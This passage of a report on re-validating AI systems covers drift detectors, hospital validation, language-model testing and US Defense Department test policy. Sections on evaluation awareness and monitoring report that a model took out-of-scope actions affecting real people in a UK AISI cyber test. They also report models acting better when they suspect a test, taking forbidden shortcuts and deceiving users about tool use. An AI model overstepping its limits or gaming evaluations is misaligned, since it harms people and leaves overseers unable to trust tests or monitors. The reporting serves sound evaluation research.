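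Suppose instead that the storm hits towns with 95% shingle roofs, 4% metal and 1% flat. The PSI is 0.37, slightly higher than before, yet the expected sensitivity rises to about 92%. The PSI measures how much the mix of roofs has changed, but not how the change affects the tool's performance. After an earthquake that hides damage under intact roofs, the PSI could be zero while the tool misses a third of the damaged buildings. The agency would do better to define its acceptable range by expected performance, such as "no mix of roofs that takes sensitivity below 87%", and use the PSI only to decide when to recalculate expected sensitivity.

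### How well drift detectors work

Recent tests give little reason to rely on a drift detector alone. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that hadn't changed, so every alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, one of them, the population stability index (PSI), raised an alarm on all 30 days.

| Cases per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
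|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

With ten groups and $n$ new cases, random variation alone gives an average population stability index (PSI) of about $9/n$. For 50 cases that is 0.18, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2, and for 200 cases it is 0.045. A small clinic that copied a bank's threshold would get alarms almost every day, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them.

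Some detectors raised few alarms because they detected very little. One called MMD raised hardly any false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced by shifting people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an older method that compares two distributions, did best, detecting the drift on up to 90% of the days when it was present. These results come from one dataset and artificial changes. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's own counts are the same with and without them.

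*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) tested methods for detecting declines in a model's performance. On one dataset, two existing detectors missed almost every decline, another method missed 25%, and the researchers' own method missed 6%. On an electricity dataset, a further detector missed 18% of the declines but was right only 72% of the time overall, compared with 92% for the new method. The new method may be a real improvement, though its developers chose the comparison. For an agency buying a monitoring product, the spread between the methods is the more useful finding. The agency could test a product by giving it a batch of photographs on which the AI tool is known to do badly.

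### Unfamiliar photographs, unfamiliar users and automatic fallback

The PSI describes a whole batch of cases, but an analyst also needs to know whether an individual photograph is unlike those in the original test. A detector of unfamiliar inputs converts each photograph into a list of numbers that describe its appearance, then measures how far that list is from the lists for the original test photographs. If even the nearest ones are too far away, the detector sends the photograph to a person. The agency must choose the cutoff. One that sends 5% of ordinary photographs to a person would add 50 needless checks in a town of 1,000 buildings, while a looser one would let more night photographs through unchecked.

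The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a detector, as the Air Force's missile program showed. Measuring an input's distance from the training data also misses some problems, since an image of a collapsed building under an intact roof can closely resemble the training images.

Usage logs can reveal new users or new uses of the tool, which analysis of the photographs cannot. For example, they might show a new group of accounts, or large exports of flags to an insurance office. They can also show whether analysts are still checking the flags. In the original test, analysts rejected 81 of 440 flags, or 18%, but the right rejection rate depends on how much damage there is. In a town with 2% damage, most flags are wrong, and equally careful analysts would reject about two-thirds of them. A rejection rate of 18% there would suggest that analysts were approving flags without looking.

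When a system leaves its validated conditions, the safest response is often for a runtime assurance wrapper to switch it automatically to a fallback. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, developers have to define where safe operation ends, which is hard when many conditions interact. The guidebook adds that the wrapper has to check that boundary in real time and needs its own testing.

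The fallback also has to be manageable for the people who carry it out. If a whole town's photographs look unfamiliar, analysts who expected about 67 flags will have 1,000 buildings to review. An agency that plans to fall back on analysts needs enough of them on call, and they need to stay in practice.

### When the right answers come late or never

All these signals are substitutes for directly comparing the tool's output with the truth, which is often known too late. If inspection reports take six weeks to arrive and a storm hits every two weeks, the agency will have used the tool on about three more towns before it learns how well the tool did in the first. Some damage is never recorded because owners repair their roofs before an inspector comes. The agency can shorten the delay by having inspectors report on a small random sample of roofs within days, even if the full results take longer.

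Acting on a system's predictions can also change the outcomes used to check them. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict which patients will deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 80 of them, along with 120 others. In a silent trial, its sensitivity is 80%, and 40% of its flags are correct. Doctors then start to act on the flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80. The hospital's records now show 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 40, so its sensitivity seems to have dropped to 67%, and only 20% of its flags seem correct. The model hasn't changed, but it looks worse because treatment prevented some of the deterioration it predicted. If the hospital retrained it on those records, the new version would underestimate how likely patients with these symptoms are to deteriorate without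 treatment.

For the damage tool, the error is in the opposite direction. If inspection records covered only the buildings it flagged, it would appear to find 100% of the damage. Retraining on these records would train it to classify every damaged building it had missed as intact.

Random visits to unflagged buildings solve the agency's problem. A hospital can't randomly withhold treatment from patients it believes are in danger, so it needs other comparisons. It can keep the results of its silent trial as a baseline, since nobody acted on those predictions. It can also introduce the model on different wards at different times and compare how patients fare, which would show both whether the alerts are accurate and whether they help.

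### Whether every hospital should test for itself

Medical researchers disagree about how much testing and monitoring each hospital should do. Many models have reached hospitals after external validation, often on one or a few datasets from elsewhere. Youssef and colleagues want to replace this with recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests a model before using it and repeats the test regularly. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, not their similarity to the hospitals that will use the model. Such datasets also can't show what local staff will do with a prediction.

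Their strongest argument concerns models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also point out that Epic responded to criticism of its sepsis model by tuning it to each hospital, in effect abandoning the idea of a single model for all hospitals.

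*From bedside to bench* defends external validation as essential for any tool that will be used outside the place where it was developed. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) also recommends testing on new data, ideally from a different region and clinical setting. But *From bedside to bench* accepts that no tool is ever fully validated and that researchers must repeat their tests as populations and care change. The two sides therefore agree that one test isn't enough, and differ mainly on how much weight to give evidence from elsewhere.

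Test results from other hospitals deserve a good deal of weight. A hospital can't run a silent trial of every product on the market, and results from many varied hospitals help it rule out the poor ones. A model can also do well in local tests by relying on shortcuts. If it was tuned at one hospital, it may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner, do well in every local test, and then fail when the hospital buys a new scanner. A test somewhere else is more likely to expose that weakness in advance.

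Recurring local validation also requires staff, records and enough patients. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) presents it as an option for places with local data and correct labels, and many small hospitals have few of either. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of US hospitals. The table covers those that used predictive AI in 2024, and appears to count only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models on their own data. Critical access hospitals are small and remote, with fewer than 25 beds.

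| Evaluated or monitored | Independent | Part of a hospital system | Critical access | Not critical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 76% | 59% | 74% |
| Bias | 31% | 62% | 47% | 60% |
| Performance after installation | 38% | 62% | 47% | 61% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in systems is growing. From 2023 to 2024, the share that evaluated accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. About half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own practices, so the true figures could be lower. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, researchers who studied an earlier round of the survey suggested that hospitals may skip evaluation because of cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, or a belief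 that it isn't required.

So far that belief is largely correct. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and CHAI, a coalition of health organisations and companies, published guidance on using AI. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) explains that the guidance calls for local validation before use and continuous monitoring afterwards, but that the Joint Commission hadn't made this a condition of accreditation. Courts could still treat the guidance as a sign of what a careful hospital does, which would put small hospitals in a difficult position. 24x7 reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification open to critical access hospitals. The first network to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest in New Jersey.

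Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same validation. Hospitals rely on state licensing instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, and an authoritative body could likewise do much of the validation once. No such body exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to fill this role, but the Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that it would favour the dominant vendors.

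Small hospitals could also pool their results. *RAISE* (2023), a proposal for the safe use of AI in radiology, notes that several small independent studies together can provide broader evidence than the data behind a product's original approval. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year and a model catches 16, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be very useful. If ten such hospitals pool their cases and the model catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%.

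The model can fail at one hospital even if the pooled figure looks good, so each hospital still needs some checks of its own. A small hospital can focus on what it can check without hundreds of patients: whether the model receives the right data, how long blood results take to arrive, how many alerts each nurse gets in a shift, and whether anyone acts on them.

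## Why general-purpose models have no settled validated scope

The damage tool and the sepsis model each do one job, so an agency or hospital can compare the conditions of an earlier test with its own. But the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, supplies it for many uses without specifying each one. Customers decide how to use it, often long after the developer has finished testing.

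Suppose the damage agency buys an assistant built on a general-purpose model to summarise inspectors' reports. Within a month, staff are also using it to translate safety notices, answer residents' questions and suggest which damaged schools to repair first. The developer may have tested the model's translation, but probably not on safety notices in the residents' languages. It almost certainly didn't test how well the model ranks damaged schools for repair. In a scope record for the assistant, the agency could fill in the version but would struggle to specify the task, the population and the users.

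Developers test these models heavily before release, using benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) and looking for selected hazards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, that developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or likely to cause failures. Such prompts are good for finding faults but can't show how common the faults will be in ordinary use. A model that fails on 5% of them might fail on one ordinary request in 50 or one in 10,000.

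### Three layers of evidence

An organisation that wants to use an assistant like this can draw on tests of the model, tests of the product built on it, and tests in the place where people will use it.

| Evidence | Who usually produces it | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model | The model's developer or an outside institute | Rejecting models that lack a necessary skill, comparing versions, finding serious hazards | A claim that a product built on the model does a particular job well |
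| Tests of the product | The company that built the assistant | A claim that the assistant finds the right documents and refuses forbidden requests, with its current settings | A claim that a customer's staff will use its answers well |
| Tests in the place of use | The organisation that uses the assistant | A claim that these staff do this job better with the assistant than without it | A claim about other jobs, other staff or a much-changed product |

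Even a realistic test leaves open how well a model will work in practice. *CardioBench* (2026) scored seven language models on heart-disease tasks drawn from one hospital's real data, and its developers say the results don't support using any of them without supervision. They want later studies to measure how well doctors and a model work together, including how much time this saves, how many of the model's errors the doctors catch and how patients fare.

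Tests of the product can reveal failures that a benchmark would score as successes. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant inside clinical research software that should only answer questions about the software. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, even a correct answer is a failure, because the product shouldn't give medical advice. Zhou recommends separate tests for the guardrails that block such requests, the software that assembles the model's instructions and documents, and the application around them.

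*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed clinicians' live use of a language model inside a health record system for 4.5 months, using their feedback to measure whether they accepted each answer. Knowing the context, such as the clinician's role and specialty, made acceptance much easier to predict. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model popular in one department will be equally useful in another. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, though, because a busy clinician can accept a wrong answer.

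### One model, many systems

An organisation can change what an assistant does without touching the model. The table gives some examples for the damage agency.

| Change | Example | Possible new failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The assistant can now search and edit the inspection calendar. | It moves a visit to the wrong street. |
| Permissions | It sends replies to residents instead of drafting them. | A mistake reaches a resident before anyone reads it. |
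| Memory | It keeps notes from earlier conversations. | It applies last year's damage report to this year's storm. |
| Instructions | A manager tells it to keep answers under 50 words. | It leaves out a warning about gas leaks. |

None of these changes would appear in the model's version number. Zhou adds that a new model version, a reworded prompt or an updated set of documents can change an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the surrounding product's code. An agency that relied on the product's software change log to decide when to retest could miss all three.

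Tools also make old accuracy figures harder to interpret, because the assistant now has to get a series of steps right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ steps succeed is

$$p^k.$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. Real assistants may do better by correcting their own mistakes, or worse if one mistake leads to others. The agency would have to test whole tasks to find out.

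A model's test results depend on its permissions and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. This is important evidence of what the model can do with that access, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for a product with safeguards and no internet access. Likewise, a clean result from such a product would be weak evidence of how the model would behave with both restrictions removed.

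### The gap in the Defense Department's testing rules

DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing, excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and "other advanced types of AI".

Several of the manual's rules would be hard to apply to a commercial language model. The independent test set must share no examples with the training data, but a buyer usually can't inspect everything the vendor trained the model on. The test set must also represent the system's operations, which is difficult if nobody has decided what those are. Summaries of an inspector's report are also harder to grade than labels of a building as damaged or intact, because a report can have many good summaries and many subtly bad ones.

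Under the manual, testing "may include" the AI model on its own, but testers must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its interaction with other components and with users. This part of the manual would carry over well to language models, and a team that wants to use one could follow it voluntarily.

DoD also published a toolkit for generative AI in December 2024, the month the manual took effect. The toolkit is guidance that can help project teams decide what to examine, but it doesn't oblige anyone to run an operational test. The department's February 2025 guidebook on AI covers developmental rather than operational testing. This gap matters more now that the department offers general-purpose models to its staff through GenAI.mil and aims to deploy new ones within 30 days of their release.

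### How benchmark scores compare with results in use

Medicine offers the clearest comparison, because researchers can run the same cases with and without human users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study that did this, using cases written by physicians. According to the summary in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), models given a complete description of each case identified the condition 95% of the time and the right course of action, such as self-care or going to hospital, 56% of the time. When people consulted the models in conversation, the figures were 34% and 44%, and people without a language model did just as well.

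Raman and colleagues then made the test more realistic one step at a time to find out where the accuracy on conditions was lost.

| Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Doctors write the question, in a single message | 95% |
| Patients write the question, in a single message | 83% |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% |
| People in the randomised study give their own final answer | 34% |

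If $\Gamma_a$ is the change in performance from dropping assumption $a$ of the benchmark, the gap between performance in use, $R_D$, and on the benchmark, $R_B$, is

$$R_D - R_B = \sum_a \Gamma_a = -12 - 19 - 30 = -61 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A better benchmark could have revealed the first two losses, for example by using patients' own words and longer conversations. But the last 30 points depend on what people do with the model's answer, which no test of the model alone can measure. The damage agency could face the same problem if a resident asks the assistant whether a cracked wall is safe. The resident might not mention that the crack is new, or might read a correct warning and stay in the house anyway.

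Raman and colleagues point out that dropping the assumptions in a different order could change the size of each step, and that the numbers may not apply to other settings. The study appeared in February 2026, so its models are older than today's.

Trained users can also fail to benefit. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The model's advice led the workers to reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes they wrote with its help. But they got no better at testing the patients who needed it, so the trial would have seemed successful if judged only by the workers' opinions.

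Other users have gained a lot from language models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial that randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to mention and which answers to doubt, though the two studies also used different cases and models.

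These results are compatible, but each would be misleading as a general answer to whether language models help with diagnosis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task, users and organisation. The student trial would give a hospital reason to hope that its nurses would benefit from using a model, but the other two suggest checking whether they do.

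Performance also varies between tasks that seem closely related. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), models usually identified a patient's abnormal results but seldom gave the recommendations that physicians had specified. No model was best at every stage of the reasoning. The models made few of the safety errors that the benchmark counted, but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean the models' answers would be safe in a clinic.

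Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with real use on a much larger scale. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted problems in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

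For problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted in 12 of 13 cases whether they would become more or less common. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts were right in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as guessing would be. This is good evidence for testing a model on ordinary requests as well as difficult ones.

The method was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it outperformed a no-change assumption on only 11 of 20 kinds of problem. It also predicted that one form of cheating would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't accurately reproduce the product's tools and surroundings. Williams and colleagues estimate that without that difference, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. So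 even the company that owns both the model and the product had trouble predicting behaviour once tools were involved.

The forecasts also have a validated scope. The researchers used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. The damage agency would upload inspection reports through a business account, so its use would be outside that scope on both counts.

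### When a model recognises a test

A test of the damage tool can be unrepresentative, but the tool doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. A language model may, because the text it receives can contain signs of a test, such as an unusually tidy scenario. Let $r_T$ be the rate of bad behaviour when the model treats the situation as a test, $r_U$ the rate when it doesn't, and $q$ the share of runs that it treats as tests. The rate that an evaluator measures is

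$$q\,r_T + (1-q)\,r_U.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects this in 90% of tests but only 5% of real uses, the evaluator will measure a misbehavior rate of 2.8% and users will experience 9.6%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluator's estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

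Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's work, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. In earlier work, UK AISI found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The piece criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell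 whether to expect better or worse behaviour in use.

It isn't obvious whether a safety test will overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real-use situations, where the models had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, so tests can make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

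*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut in one artificial task. When the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, the difference between two successive versions suggests that evaluators need to measure this effect again for each new model.

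A model can also mistake real use for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the British incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thought nobody was real.

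Testing on real work can reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. A silent trial should have a similar advantage, since the damage agency's assistant would be summarising genuine reports. But a silent trial can't safely reproduce rare emergencies or deliberate attacks, so evaluators still need artificial scenarios for those.

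Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss, but it too has become less dependable. AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, and organisations often use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

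### Testing every use or relying on monitoring

Some evaluators would require separate validation for every use of a general-purpose model. Others would validate its broad abilities once, then rely on monitoring and limits on use.

The best argument for testing each use is that monitoring only the model misses some failures. In the conversations that Raman and colleagues analysed, the model was right much more often than the people who consulted it. Checking its answers would have counted many of those conversations as successes. Only a test that followed people to their final decision could show that they did no better than people without a model. Accurate monitoring data can also be insufficient. Lin and colleagues argue that records an organisation collects to detect incidents don't automatically support claims about a system's performance, because they may cover the wrong outcomes or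 conditions.

The first argument for broad validation is the number of uses. If the agency's staff find 200 uses for the assistant and each takes one tester two weeks to validate, the work will take almost eight years, and the model will have been replaced long before it is finished. The study by Williams and colleagues covered four OpenAI releases in about seven months, so a hospital that spent six months on a trial could easily finish with results for a model the vendor had already replaced. Strict rules might also lead staff to use assistants without telling anyone, which would leave the organisation with neither tests nor monitoring.

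Supporters of broad validation can add that real use exposes problems no test designer would have thought of, and that one method can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, along with the weaknesses of each. Limits on use don't depend on predicting the model's behaviour. For example, the damage agency's assistant can't send a wrong message if it has no means of sending messages, whatever the model's test score.

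How a use is tested should depend mainly on whether someone would notice a mistake in time to correct it. An inspector who reads an AI summary of their own report will probably spot an error and can fix it in a minute. Broad tests of the model, a few tests of the product and occasional checks of the summaries are enough for such uses, without a separate trial for each. A resident who gets bad advice about a cracked wall may not notice until the wall falls. The evidence from medicine strongly favours a separate test with real residents in this case, because benchmarks and monitoring logs don't record what residents do with the advice.

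The agency can limit the number of tests by grouping uses that have the same task, kind of user, permissions and consequences of error. Summaries of storm reports and flood reports could share a test if the same inspectors check both. Drafting replies to residents would need its own test, with staff correcting the drafts before they go out. If the agency later let the assistant send those replies itself, staff would no longer catch its mistakes as they did in the test, even though the model and the wording might stay the same.

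## How the US Defense Department applies its own guidance

Few institutions have written as much guidance as DoD on when a changed AI system needs new testing. Its testers can follow it only if they have enough time, enough staff, and the power to delay a system that isn't ready. Since May 2025, the department has made all three harder to get.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its current AI strategy on 9 January 2026 in a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Four of the strategy's measures affect re-validation.

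The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This will be a primary criterion when the department buys models. If a unit used an assistant for 20 kinds of task, and each took one tester two weeks to test, the unit would need ten testers to finish in four weeks. With two testers, it would finish four tasks in that time and have to rely on old evidence for the other 16, or keep the old model for them. Hegseth discourages keeping the old model, writing that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old".

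The 30 days start at public release, so the department could gain some time by negotiating earlier access. It could also save time by using automatic checks to identify which tasks people need to test again.

The strategy also promotes GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel. The main change is that individual users can decide on new uses themselves. Someone has to approve the purchase of a new radar, but a clerk with a GenAI.mil account could, within minutes, start using it to rank candidates for promotion. No one would have formally decided to expand the system's use, so there would have been no occasion to ask for a test.

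Under the third measure, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapon programmes. But Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 are the department's own rules, so the board can apparently waive the criteria for retesting a system and perhaps the senior review of a changed autonomous weapon. Hegseth doesn't require the board to set an end date for its waivers or to publish them, so outsiders might never learn that it had waived a test.

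The same Under Secretary oversees developmental testing and, as GAO notes, has supervised CDAO since August 2025. One official in charge of both speed and early testing could settle disputes quickly, but a developmental tester who objects to a waiver may have to challenge a decision by their own superior's board.

Finally, Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. Under such terms, a supplier can't forbid a lawful use that it considers unsuitable. The department can still test a system and exclude uses itself, but it loses a check from the company that knows the model best. A legal review can't replace that check, because a use can be lawful and still work badly. For example, no law would stop army engineers from using a storm-damage tool after an earthquake.

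### The case for moving fast

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a November 2025 speech, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the department buys something that doesn't work well, and operational risk is the danger to troops and their mission. For example, a patrol that gets a passable translation tool this month may avoid a misunderstanding that would have happened before a better tool arrived.

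The trade is less attractive if the tool fails in the field, because the acquisition risk then becomes an operational one. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether users would notice a mistake. A soldier can ask a villager to repeat a badly translated sentence, but may have no way to tell that a target-recognition system has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

GAO has found good evidence that the department is slow to deliver weapons. It reported in 2025 that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capabilities, compared with 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. In December 2025 it recommended involving testers earlier, testing in short repeated cycles and collecting users' feedback throughout, practices largely missing from the department's policies for most of its weapons spending. The department fully agreed with seven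 of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the department had not addressed any of the 13 by 12 August 2026.

GAO doesn't think testing is usually the underlying cause of delay. Programmes often start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how they will do in tests, and the tests then reveal the problems. Skipping the tests would leave those problems in the weapons. In November 2025, Hegseth nonetheless ordered the department to reduce test oversight and modernise its test facilities. GAO had already drafted its report, so it didn't assess whether those changes would help.

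Hegseth's strongest argument is for field experiments, in which operators would try AI tools and send feedback "within days not years". Earlier evidence from medicine supports this. When Thai clinics used Google's eye model, slow internet connections lengthened the queues, which no laboratory test would have shown. An army exercise could likewise show whether tired soldiers still check a tool's output.

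An exercise provides validation evidence only if someone plans it as a test. Suppose ten teams of engineers search a training town where the organisers know which buildings are unsafe. Five teams have the damage tool, and five have only the photographs. The organisers can compare how many unsafe buildings each group finds and how long it takes. If they only hand out the tool and count how often the engineers open it, they will learn how much it is used but not whether it helps.

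Hegseth asks for both kinds of information. CDAO must set criteria for robust experiments and measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on these measures. Use is much easier to count than effect, so project leaders may be tempted to focus on raising it. But the two can diverge, as they did for the health workers who preferred the notes they wrote with a language model but got no better at testing the right patients.

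One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite fighting units with elite technology developers. They may be the best people to invent new tactics, but they would probably also notice and work around faults that would defeat an ordinary unit. For this reason, federal law defines operational testing in terms of typical military users, so a system that succeeded in an experiment with an elite unit would still need operational testing.

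### GenAI.mil in its first year

The department doesn't always move as fast as the strategy suggests. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was joining the platform, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the department added it for unclassified work on 31 August, nearly seven months later, after months of security testing. This isn't necessarily a missed target, since the 30-day target applies to new models, and adding a new supplier to a secure platform probably takes longer than updating a model already there. But the delay shows that the department will still hold back a popular product until some tests are complete.

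Security testing can reveal whether an assistant might leak data or let an intruder into a network, but not whether it summarises a maintenance log correctly. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the platform expanded beyond Google's Gemini. If a unit had tested a task with Gemini and then switched to ChatGPT or Grok, it would need to test the task again, because accuracy also depends on the model.

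More than two million people used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department's top AI official, responding to calls for slower AI development, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The number of users shows demand for the platform, but it also makes small error rates important. As a hypothetical example, if each user asked one question, 1% of the answers were seriously wrong, and users caught 90% of those errors, about 2,000 would still get through in a week. Many real errors would be harmless, but finding the harmful ones would require measuring error rates for particular tasks.

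### Fewer people to oversee operational tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether the armed forces test their weapons realistically. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and deliver weapons faster. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. GAO counted 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

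The recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the group that assesses cyber security had nine of its former ten posts, while the land warfare group had five of 19. According to Military Times, the office also closed a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Emerging technologies would normally include AI, though other groups may have taken over some of the directorate's work.

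The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. In each of the four years before 2025, it had overseen between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

Even with the shorter list, the office has more work per person, based on a rough comparison of programmes per authorised civilian post.

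| | Programmes | Civilian posts | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 265 | 126 | 2.1 |
| June 2025 | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

The posts include administrators and exclude military staff, so the last column doesn't show any one person's workload. It also counts a simple radio and a stealth bomber equally.

Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that the cuts had increased the risk of "undocumented operational shortfalls" in the weapons troops receive. If nobody has documented that a sensor fails in heavy rain, for example, a commander can't plan around the weather, and troops may discover the fault during a mission. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Losing that data is a particular problem for re-validation, because testers need the old results to judge whether a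 new version is worse.

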